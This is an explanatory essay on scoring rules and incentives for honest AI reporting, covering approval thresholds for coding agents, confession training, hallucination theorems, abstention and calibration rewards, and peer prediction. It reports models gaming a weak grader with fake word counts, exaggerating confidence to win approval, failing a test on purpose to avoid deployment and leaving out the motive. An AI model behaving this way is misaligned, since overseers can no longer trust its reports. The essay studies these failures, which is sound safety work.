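The developer also has to keep the competition zero-sum outside the scoring formula. If the developer gives predictors a bonus for high accuracy, or discards pairs of models whose forecasts are often far from the outcomes, both predictors benefit when the company chooses the more predictable project. That restores the original incentive to understate A.

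## Can a score keep a report honest when the report also earns approval?

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who care about the decision their forecast informs as well as their score. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it.

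Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is at least 40%. The forecaster is scored by Brier loss and values the kickback as much as a 0.04 reduction in that loss. If they believe there is a 30% chance of rain, saying 40% raises their expected loss by 0.01 and earns them the kickback. They would tell the same lie if they believed the chance was anywhere between 20% and 40%.

Boutilier proposes deducting the value of the kickback from the forecaster's pay whenever the mayor books the hall, so that only the Brier score is left. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The mayor can keep the 40% threshold secret, as long as the forecaster trusts the mayor to make the right deduction afterwards. But a forecaster who expects the deductions to exceed the pay may refuse to take part.

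The mayor also has to know how much the kickback is worth. If the mayor deducts only 0.03, a gain of 0.01 remains, and the forecaster lies only when their belief is between 30% and 40%. In general, if the mayor knows each of the expert's benefits to within δ, the expert can't gain more than 2δ by lying. The remaining lies do limited harm because they happen near the threshold, where the choice of venue matters least to the mayor.

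### A bar for AI agents

Lovén and Tarkoma apply Boutilier's model to AI agents that need permission to act, but they assume that nobody can make the deduction. Suppose a coding agent reports the chance that its change to a program will work, and the developer uses this report to decide whether to merge the change without human review. A working change is worth 2 to the developer, a faulty one −3, and sending the change to a reviewer 0. Merging without review is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%.

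An agent that believes the chance is p and reports r tries to maximise

γq(r) − β(r − p)².

Here q(r) is the probability of approval after a report of r, γ is the value of approval to the agent, and β is the weight on accuracy. The squared term is the extra Brier loss from misreporting, and other proper scores have a corresponding term. γ and β affect the agent's choice only through their ratio, γ/β. If the ratio is 0.04, approval exactly offsets the penalty for misreporting by 20 percentage points, because 0.2² = 0.04.

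If the developer sets the bar at 60%, every agent with a chance above 40% will claim at least 60% and get approval. If the developer sets it at 80%, the agents behave like this:

| Agent's belief | Penalty for reporting 80% | Best report | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0900 | 50% | No |
| 55% | 0.0625 | 55% | No |
| 65% | 0.0225 | 80% | Yes |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 80% | Yes |
| 90% | 0.0100 | 90% | Yes |

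The developer now approves exactly the agents with a chance above 60%, even though those between 60% and 80% overstate it. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the developer gains 0.4 per request on average, the same as it would with honest agents and a bar of 60%. If it set that bar for agents who overstate their chances like these, it would gain only 0.3.

Lovén and Tarkoma call the 80% bar the reserve. It is the report at which an agent at the break-even point would lose exactly as much in accuracy score as it gains from approval. They prove that this kind of bar works for every strictly proper score, as long as approval isn't too valuable. With the logarithmic score and the same numbers, the reserve is about 73%. The reserve doesn't depend on how common each belief is, so the developer doesn't need to know how many agents are competent.

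People can therefore make good decisions from dishonest reports if they know how the reporter exaggerates. The reports are less useful to anyone else. All agents between 60% and 80% give the same report, so nobody can tell a 61% chance from a 79% chance. That doesn't matter if the developer discards the number after deciding, but it would matter to a doctor reading a triage score or an insurer setting a premium.

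### Why the best rule breaks honesty

Honesty is optimal for every agent only if the chance of approval doesn't depend on the report. If it does, some agents can gain from a small lie, because its accuracy penalty is so slight.

Some rules do less damage than others. Suppose the developer uses an affine (straight-line) rule and approves each request with a probability equal to the report. Under the Brier score, almost every agent then reports its belief plus γ/(2β), or two percentage points, and the developer can recover the belief by subtracting two points. But an agent with a 30% chance of success gets approval 32% of the time, and the developer's average gain falls to about 0.16.

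Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no affine rule is the best one if perfect screening is possible. Perfect screening means never approving agents below 60% and always approving those above it, and an affine rule can't make that jump because its graph is a straight line. A developer who picks the rule that leads to the best decisions therefore also gives the agents a reason to lie, so the conflict doesn't come from a careless choice of rule.

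Perfect screening is possible in this example only if γ/β is at most 0.16. Above that, an agent with a 60% chance would gain even by claiming 100%. The developer can still approve only some reports of 100%. If γ/β is 0.32, approving half of them makes lying worthwhile only for agents above 60%, but it also means rejecting half of the good requests.

A sharp bar may be hard to defend in practice, because it treats 79.9% and 80% so differently. The developer could instead let the chance of approval rise in a straight line from 0 at 70% to 1 at 80%, which would approve the same agents. An agent at 65% still reports 80%, because it gains more from approval with each extra point than it loses in accuracy. If the line starts at 60% instead, the rise is too gradual. The agent at 65% then reports only 75% and gets approval three quarters of the time, while an agent at 58% reports 68% and gets approval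 40% of the time.

A continuous rule can screen perfectly only if it is steep enough somewhere. For the Brier score, its slope must reach at least 2 divided by the distance from the break-even point to the reserve, which is 2/0.2 = 10 in this example.

Smoothness matters much less. A smooth rule has to flatten out as it reaches the point where approval is certain, so some agents would stop slightly short of that point to keep their reports more accurate. But the developer can make the loss from rounding off the corner as small as they like. A rule that is slightly too shallow also loses little, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope. With a maximum slope of 9 instead of 10, a suitable rule would lose less than 0.0001 of the average gain of 0.4.

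Getting γ/β wrong is a bigger problem. If the ratio is really 0.09, a developer who sets the bar at 80% approves every agent above 50%, and if it is really 0.01, the developer approves only those above 70%. Either mistake reduces the average gain to 0.375. If the agents are honest, the gain falls to 0.3, because the developer rejects everyone between 60% and 80%. The ratio comes from the agent's training, and the developer may be able to estimate it only roughly.

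A developer who controls the training has other options. Making accuracy count four times as much would halve the largest exaggeration and lower the reserve to 70%. The developer could also subtract γ from the agent's reward after each approval, as Boutilier suggests, and set the bar at 60%. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that this would make the reports honest without improving the decisions. Like the reserve, the deduction requires an estimate of γ. Alternatively, the developer could use the reward described earlier for merged code changes, which gives the agent the developer's own stakes in the outcome. Boutilier shows that no deduction is necessary if the expert and the decision maker always want the same decision.

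### The trilemma

In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose its action as well as its report. They prove that if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the bar for approval, no agent can choose the most useful action, state the real chance of success on every task, and always get approval. The proof is that an honest report about such an action is also below the bar, so the agent doesn't get approval.

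Any two of the goals are compatible under a sharp approval threshold. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a difficult task can report 50% and accept a refusal, claim 80% to get approval, or switch to an easier version of the task that it can do reliably.

The premises are realistic, since every current system has trouble with some tasks. But the conclusion is less troubling than it sounds, because the developer set the bar to stop agents from acting alone when they are likely to fail, and so has no reason to want an agent that always gets approval. The danger is that agents have an incentive to exaggerate, which Boutilier had already shown.

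The theorem also requires honest reports on each task, which is a stronger condition than good calibration overall. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 50% chance on the rest, and the bar for approval is 60%. If it always reports 70%, it always gets approval and is perfectly calibrated, so an ordinary calibration test can't catch it. Even a consistent exaggeration takes a long time to detect. By Lovén and colleagues' bound, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of ten percentage points with a 5% error rate, but one of a single point could take 60,000.

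Training may not lead a model to the most rewarding lie. With a sharp approval bar at 80%, a model that honestly reports 65% gets a lower reward if it reports 66%, so training in small steps could leave it honest. It would learn to exaggerate only if it sometimes reported 80% and training reinforced those reports. An approval rule that rises gradually from 65% would reward even tiny exaggerations. If the model does stay honest, a developer who sets the bar at the reserve will turn down many good requests.

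Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment with 540 configurations, sampling several answers from a model and keeping the one with the best score. The results supported all five of their predictions, and they repeated the finding with two more families of open models. However, a score that includes approval will tend to favour overconfident answers whenever the sample contains them. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that the incentive exists than how far ordinary training would push a model towards overconfidence.

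*Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) proves that honesty is an AI system's best choice whatever information it has. This does not contradict the impossibility results, because the system earns only a strictly proper score and Lovén explicitly leaves out other incentives. Honesty is then optimal almost by definition. The new result is a safety margin against one kind of misreport, which Lovén establishes with computer assistance for outcomes with two to four dimensions. The margin disappears in every case Lovén checked with six or seven dimensions, although honesty is still optimal there.

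Lovén and colleagues suggest splitting the system into an agent that acts and a critic that reports the agent's chance of success. The developer rewards the critic only for accuracy, so the critic gains nothing from approval. The critic has to know as much about the agent's chances as the agent does. Small errors also matter, because an error of five percentage points barely affects the critic's Brier loss but could let through tasks whose chance of success is up to five points below the approval threshold.

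### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the rewards within a single model. After the model answers, it is prompted to list the instructions it should have followed, explain whether it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model grades this confession only for honesty, and the grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps whatever reward it got by cheating and earns another for the admission.

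This is not a proper scoring rule, because the grader doesn't know for certain whether the model followed its instructions. Honesty is the best choice only if the grader is more likely to accept an honest confession than a false denial.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that a model usually earns more by confessing honestly, because honesty is easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with code that merely passes the tests. Cheating then earns more. The model might also have a 50% chance of getting away with denying this in its confession. But it can easily point to the lines of code where it cheated, and if the grader accepts such evidence more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more than denying it.

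OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a weak grader. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the grader missed more of these failures. The same weak grader scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues think the grader could recognise a mistake once the model pointed it out, even though it couldn't find the mistake by itself.

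OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction without admitting it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that the model failed to admit would be higher. If it broke instructions half the time, for example, it would have hidden or missed 8.8% of its violations.

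Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly accurate even before training. When it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to admit that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. OpenAI's alignment blog also describes training agents to report their own misbehaviour, which left far fewer successful attacks undetected in tests.

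OpenAI found that most of the missed violations came from confusion, as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A reward for honesty can't fix this confusion. Barak and colleagues add that a model might honestly answer the questions in the confession form but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. Reading the model's written reasoning might reveal some of those problems.

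Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely admitted to each of four traits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a specific, alarming confession from a control model with no planted misbehaviour. If 5% of models have a hidden trait and always admit it, while the others falsely admit it 20% of the time, only about one confession in five is true.

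The argument that honesty is easier is also weakest when misbehaviour is hard to detect, which is when it matters most. A grader can easily confirm that a sentence has the wrong number of words, but a subtle attempt to manipulate someone may leave little evidence. The grader might then accept a denial 95% of the time and a confession only 90%, so training would favour the denial. In a comment quoted by RNWY, the researcher Fabien Roger makes a similar objection about cases where humans struggle to detect manipulation and the AI is confident that nobody is evaluating it.

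### Acting on a confession

In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, separate rewards work by setting γ to zero for the confession. They say this is the only remedy on their list that fully restores honesty, but that it isn't available to someone who wants to base the approval decision on the same report.

This matters because OpenAI expects people to use confessions to monitor models in training and after release. Suppose the grader accepts an honest confession 90% of the time and a denial 50% of the time, and acceptance earns a reward of 1. Honesty then earns 0.4 more than denial on average. But suppose the developer also blocks any answer that the model admits was bad, so the model loses a task reward of 1 when it confesses. Denial then earns 0.6 more than honesty, because the confession now also affects whether the answer is approved.

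The developer could avoid this by giving the task reward even for blocked answers, which is another form of Boutilier's remedy, but training would then continue to reinforce the cheating. The developer could instead act on confessions only after training, when the model no longer receives rewards. Even then, a developer who compares several versions of a model and releases the one that confesses least may be choosing the version that hides its cheating best.

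Separate rewards don't fully separate the two outputs either, because the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids one side of this problem by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model answers. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the main model behaves. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing the weights, because a model that confesses can draw on the internal activity that produced its answer.

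A developer also can't remove a stake that comes from the model itself. Boutilier's forecaster wants the kickback whatever the mayor pays for accuracy, and a model that wanted to influence its own deployment would have a similar reason to hide things. One of OpenAI's tests comes close to this situation. The model is told that scoring above 50% will prevent its deployment, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. This was the test on which confessions seemed to get worse after training. Barak and colleagues checked the cases by hand and found that most were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. That omission isn't enough to show deliberate concealment, but it leaves out the motive, which a developer would most need to know.

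## Must a language model sometimes state falsehoods with confidence?

A language model can also say false things when it has no stake in the result. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Several theorems show that hallucinations are unavoidable, each under conditions that a developer may be able to change.

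### Facts that appear only once

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a model that predicts text well will make up facts, even if everything in its training data is true. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good text predictor will produce them too, but nearly all the ones it makes up will be false.

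How often this happens depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. Suppose the data contain a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data don't contain that birthday. The removed statement is almost equivalent to a new one from the same source, so about 20% of new statements will also give a birthday that the data don't contain. This way of estimating how much is missing from a sample goes back to Alan Turing.

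A text predictor has to complete these statements too. If people usually give a date, so will the model, but for an unfamiliar person it can only pick one of 365 dates at random. It will therefore state a false birthday about 20% of the time. (This counts each person in proportion to how often people write about them, so a celebrity's birthday counts for more than a stranger's.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They showed that producing valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can serve as a judge of answers, by accepting those to which it gives a probability above some cut-off. For birthdays the cut-off is 1/364, because each question has 364 wrong dates. Suppose we test this judge on a mixture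 of half real statements and half random errors. Then

model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often answers above the cut-off appear in the model's output and how often they appear in real text.

In the birthday example, the model gives each date for an unfamiliar person a probability of 1/365, so the judge rejects the true date along with the false ones. These rejected truths make up 20% of the real statements, or 10% of the whole test. Each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If δ is zero, the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 0.1 − 2/364, or about 19.5%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

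The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a wrong date, the model gives that date a probability above 1/364, but the date makes up at most 1/728 of the test questions about that person. Each such error is therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. If the judge rejects a true date, real text contains an answer to which the model gives a low probability. A calibrated model gives such low-probability answers the same total probability as they have in real text. Valid answers can account for very little of that total, so most of it must go to errors.

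Kalai and colleagues also prove that, for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus δ and some corrections. The corrections lower the bound from 20% to about 19% with a billion statements, and to about 8% with a million. The bound can't be much higher, because a simple calibrated method has an error rate of about 20%.

Pretraining keeps δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict text better by raising or lowering the probability of all the answers above the cut-off together. But a developer doesn't have to keep δ small after pretraining. Suppose the model now says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person, while real text always gives a date. The model then makes no errors. All its answers are above the cut-off, compared with 80% of the answers in real text, so δ is 0.2 and the bound no longer requires any errors.

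The theorem therefore shows that a model can't closely imitate people's writing without making things up. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and note that later training already reduces it but makes the model less calibrated. Calibration here concerns how well the model imitates text, so a model that abstains can still be perfectly calibrated in the confidence it states.

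A model that abstains loses some true answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) describe results showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss some valid text. The loss is tiny for birthdays the model doesn't know, because a random guess would be right only one time in 365.

The bound doesn't explain every hallucination either. Models have often invented academic references, although authors and publishers list most papers in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such models may lack the capacity to store all the titles, in which case looking them up in a database would help. Poor design can also cause errors. Language models from the 1980s chose each word using only the two before it. After "out of", such a model has the same input whether the sentence began with "She lost it" or "He lost it", so it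 will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much data it has.

A made-up birthday may be dishonest as well as false. A model that gives 3 July a probability of 1/365 doesn't believe that the birthday is 3 July, so answering a question with an unqualified "3 July" overstates the model's confidence by a wide margin. But a pretrained model only produces the kind of text that people write, so its output may not report a belief.

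### Grades that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but under the usual right-or-wrong grading, even a poor guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that developers also use such scores to choose data, training methods and which models to release, so the incentive to guess isn't limited to the training reward. They found that only one of ten influential benchmarks, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's instructions, graders could score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

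Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes almost four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues then told both models to guess if unsure, because only right answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's earlier, lower score had come from not guessing when unsure.

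An evaluator can remove the incentive to guess by giving a reward t for abstaining, where a right answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0. An answer with a chance p of being right earns p on average, so the model should answer only if p is above t. The evaluator could instead give 0 for abstaining and charge a penalty for errors. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns the first rule into the second, with a penalty of t/(1 − t). The incentives are the same:

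| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty | Average score for answering with a 60% chance, under the penalty | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Some confident falsehoods will remain under any such rule. If a model answers only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right, up to one answer in ten will still be wrong. The evaluator can choose how many errors to tolerate, but can rule them out only by requiring the model to be certain before it answers.

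The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. A wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can hold. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess in a quiz and abstain when errors are serious.

In February 2026, they tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. Without a stated rule, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% to 9% of questions and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. But it also removed some right answers, so it lowered accuracy. These are the average scores without and with the safeguard:

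| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. Without it, all four models had negative scores at those penalties, so they would have done better by never answering. They were too confident even when given the penalty for an error.

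The safeguard's advantage comes mostly from the penalty, since a penalty of 1 favoured the safeguard even when the models didn't know about the penalty. Stating the rule mainly helped the models adjust, raising GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18. The gains at penalty 0 come from a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The experiment shows that better scoring would favour a safeguard that developers now have a reason to avoid, but it didn't involve training any models with the new scores.

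In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way. They rewarded Qwen3-14B, an open model, with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the same rule on a different scale. They compared four versions of the training across twelve reinforcement learning runs, and none of the changes brought a consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might do better.

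A separate selector, which left the original model's answers unchanged and learned to estimate which were right, worked better. On the TriviaQA question set, using thresholds of 65% and 85%, the system with the selector answered 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%. With a simpler filter based on the original model's own confidence, it answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. But on another set, NQ-Open, the selector did worse than a system that never answers. Terven and colleagues had adjusted its confidence estimates using only TriviaQA. Their automatic grading could also reject correct answers with unexpected wording, although the TriviaQA result held up in a partial check by people. A good scoring rule rewards a model for recognizing when it is likely to be wrong, but doesn't ensure that what it learns will carry over to new questions.

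### Components as bidders

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the problem inside the model. The paper describes a model's components as bidders in an "auction of ideas". They could be attention heads, for example, which pick out relevant information from earlier words. Each component has its own knowledge and competes to influence the answer. Ideally, the auction would have four properties:

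- Truthfulness: each component does best by reporting its knowledge honestly, whatever the others report.
- Conservation: the credits and charges for the components' contributions add up to zero.
- Participation: no component with relevant knowledge loses by contributing.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that no mechanism can have all four properties if the components' knowledge is "contested", which roughly means they all hold the same relevant fact. The proof uses Laffont and Green's theorem, which is also why the neighbours with a shared project couldn't always balance their budget.

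Suppose two components each either reveal a fact or withhold it. Truthfulness and optimality fix each component's payment except for a fee, which can depend only on what the other component reports. Leaving aside the loss from errors, conservation requires the two fees to add up to the value of the best answer. If we take the total of the fees when both reveal, subtract the totals for the two cases where only one does, and add the total when neither does, every fee cancels, so the values must cancel too. They do if the components hold different facts worth 1 each, because 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If both hold the same fact, the second adds nothing, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so no choice of fees satisfies conservation. With three or more components, this failure requires all of them to hold the same fact, not just each pair to share one.

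Karpowicz states that the theorem doesn't prove the answer is false, and that the proof never uses participation. The account can balance if honesty only has to be best on average rather than against every possible report. The problem also disappears if some available answer expresses all the relevant truth.

The comparison of components to bidders is also doubtful. A bidder wants the painting for themselves, but an attention head has no goal separate from the model's. Training adjusts all the heads together to reduce a single loss, so they are more like members of a team. If every member wants the best overall answer, honesty is best even without payments, so the account balances at zero.

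Even if the components did compete, it isn't clear why their budget would have to balance. Someone has to cover any shortfall in the neighbours' payments, but nobody has to make up the difference when a model's training penalties don't add up to zero. Karpowicz suggests that attention could play the role of money, since each head has a fixed amount to divide among the words, but presents this as a proposal, not an established fact.

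Karpowicz gives two more proofs that don't assume the components are strategic. In one, components state probabilities for the next word, and the model averages them. Suppose one component gives the word that actually comes next a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%. The average, 50%, has a logarithmic loss of 0.69, while the components' losses average 1.20. Karpowicz interprets the gap of 0.51 as excess confidence. But an average can never be more confident in a word than its most confident component. The paper itself cites a finding that averages of different calibrated forecasts tend to be too cautious.

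The last proof concerns transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer adds up its components' scores for each word, then turns the totals into probabilities. Karpowicz adds up the components' logarithmic losses and subtracts the loss of the model's final forecast. Suppose two components each give two words a 50–50 chance. The final forecast is also 50–50, so it is no more confident than either component. All three forecasts have a loss of 0.69, so the subtraction leaves a gap of 0.69. Treating the two components as one removes the gap without changing the model's output. Karpowicz acknowledges that the gap depends on how we divide the model up, and doesn't treat it as evidence that a particular answer is unsupported.

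The paper's opening example suggests a simpler explanation. Someone asks how trade talks ended, and the model knows that the talks took place but not their outcome. It could say exactly that. Karpowicz objects that users may find this answer unsatisfying and that training favours complete stories. Those are problems with how people grade answers, which a developer can change.

Karpowicz also proposes checking whether an answer claims no more than a chosen body of evidence supports. Under suitable conditions, a program can do this without determining whether the answer is true. An answer that passes the check can still be false if the evidence is wrong.

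### Paying for stated confidence

A reward for abstaining reveals only whether a model's confidence is above a threshold. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* elicits the confidence itself. It is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence q. If a model follows the abstention rule, answering whenever q is above t and scoring 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong, its average score over every threshold from 0 to 1 is exactly half this reward. Developers who use the reward don't have to choose a threshold during training, because users can apply their own thresholds to the stated confidence.

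It isn't obvious that such a reward encourages correct answers. A model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and have no Brier loss. Suppose its best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 30% confidence earns

0.3 − (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.09,

while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0. The best answer wins, as it does for any chance above zero.

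The logarithmic score doesn't work in the same way, although it is also strictly proper. The honest best answer now earns

0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31,

and the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0. With this score, the wrong answer wins whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 to 5 lowers that figure to about 2%, but no finite bonus removes the problem. The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* shows why. The bonus must be at least as large as the biggest possible difference between the loss after a right answer and the loss after a wrong one. For the Brier score that difference is never more than 1, but for the logarithmic score it grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

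The paper tested the Brier version on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One set of models trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. Here are the accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points:

| Test questions | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7%, ECE 53 | 63.0%, ECE 37 | 62.1%, ECE 3 |
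| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | 53.3%, ECE 40 | 53.9%, ECE 46 | 56.2%, ECE 21 |
| Mathematics | 56.1%, ECE 39 | 72.9%, ECE 26 | 72.7%, ECE 10 |
| Five other sets, after mathematics training | 47.8%, ECE 45 | 52.5%, ECE 49 | 50.9%, ECE 25 |

The calibration reward had almost no effect on accuracy for the kinds of question used in training. It made the model's confidence much more reliable on those questions and somewhat more reliable on other kinds. Training on correctness alone made calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question worse than before training. The calibration reward also improved the Brier loss, which, unlike expected calibration error (ECE), cannot reward dishonest forecasts. On HotpotQA, the Brier loss was 0.21 with the calibration reward and 0.37 with the reward for correctness alone.

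The models also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence. Leaving out the analysis raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 3 to 9 points. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 37 to 34, so the reward mattered much more than the instruction.

Even with the calibration reward, the models' average error on unfamiliar questions was more than 20 points, which is large. They could also give high confidence to answers that contradicted one another. The reward makes accurate confidence optimal on the training questions, but it can't ensure that a model's confidence will be accurate on other subjects.

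*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tried to improve on this by also asking the model for its confidence in its reasoning. The model loses reward for any difference between its two confidences when the answer is right, and for being confident in its reasoning when the answer is wrong. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen3-8B had a lower ECE with this method than with the earlier calibration reward (17 points versus 22) and higher accuracy (51.6% versus 51.0%).

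Their tests also suggest that the earlier calibration reward can reduce accuracy more than the original experiments showed. On mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 59.5% accuracy with the ordinary reward, 52.1% with the earlier calibration reward and 56.7% with the new one.

However, the new reward no longer makes honesty optimal, because the model can reduce the extra penalties by lowering both confidences. If the two penalties each have a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating about 58%. With weights of 0.1, it should state about 69%. This bias may help correct models that are still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it would teach a model that was already well calibrated to understate its chances of being right.

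## Can setting reporters against one another replace checking their answers?

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence works only if someone can find out whether its answers are right. Even a zero-sum contest between forecasters can't be scored without a known outcome. But an evaluator may be unable in practice to tell whether a long contract contains a loophole, or whether a product is any good. Economists have therefore designed payments that depend only on how people's reports compare, and AI researchers have proposed contests in which one model attacks another's answer.

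### Paying for agreement

Suppose 90% of the products on a website are good, and each reviewer judges a product correctly 80% of the time. The website pays two reviewers a bonus if they agree. One of them tries a product and thinks it is bad. Good products make a bad impression in 18% of all cases (0.9 × 0.2) and bad products do so in 8% (0.1 × 0.8), so this one is still good with probability 18/26, or about 69%. The chance that the other reviewer calls it good is

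0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2 ≈ 0.62.

A reviewer who honestly says "bad" therefore earns the bonus only 38% of the time, but would earn it 62% of the time by saying "good". If both reviewers work this out, they will call every product good, and their reviews will contain no information about the products.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, fix this with a method they call peer prediction, which turns each review into a forecast of the other one. The website treats "bad" as a 62% forecast that the other reviewer will say "good", and "good" as a 78% forecast. It then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Someone who thinks the product is bad believes there is a 62% chance that the other reviewer will say "good", so an honest review gives them the forecast they would choose. Under the Brier score, their expected loss is 0.237 if they are honest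 and 0.265 if they lie.

The website's operator has to know the 90% and 80% figures, and the reviewers have to agree with them. Economists call these shared beliefs a common prior, which Miller and colleagues suggest estimating from past reviews. The payments also have to be large enough to make a careful review worthwhile. In this example, someone who says "good" without trying the product has an expected loss only about 0.007 higher than an honest reviewer's. If a careful review takes effort worth £1, the payment must therefore fall by at least £136 for each unit of Brier loss.

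Prelec's Bayesian truth serum still needs a common prior, but the website doesn't have to know it. People get a proper score for predicting the group's answers, and each person's own answer earns

ln(share of people who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. With a large group of honest reviewers, the scores are:

| Product | Share saying "bad" | Predicted share | Score for "bad" | Score for "good" |
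|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 24% | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| Bad | 80% | 34% | 0.85 | −1.17 |

Someone who had a bad experience with the product still gives it a 69% chance of being good. But they expect to score 0.13 by saying "bad" and −0.31 by saying "good", because their experience is evidence that others had a bad one too. They therefore expect "bad" to be a more common answer than the group predicts.

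### Other equilibria

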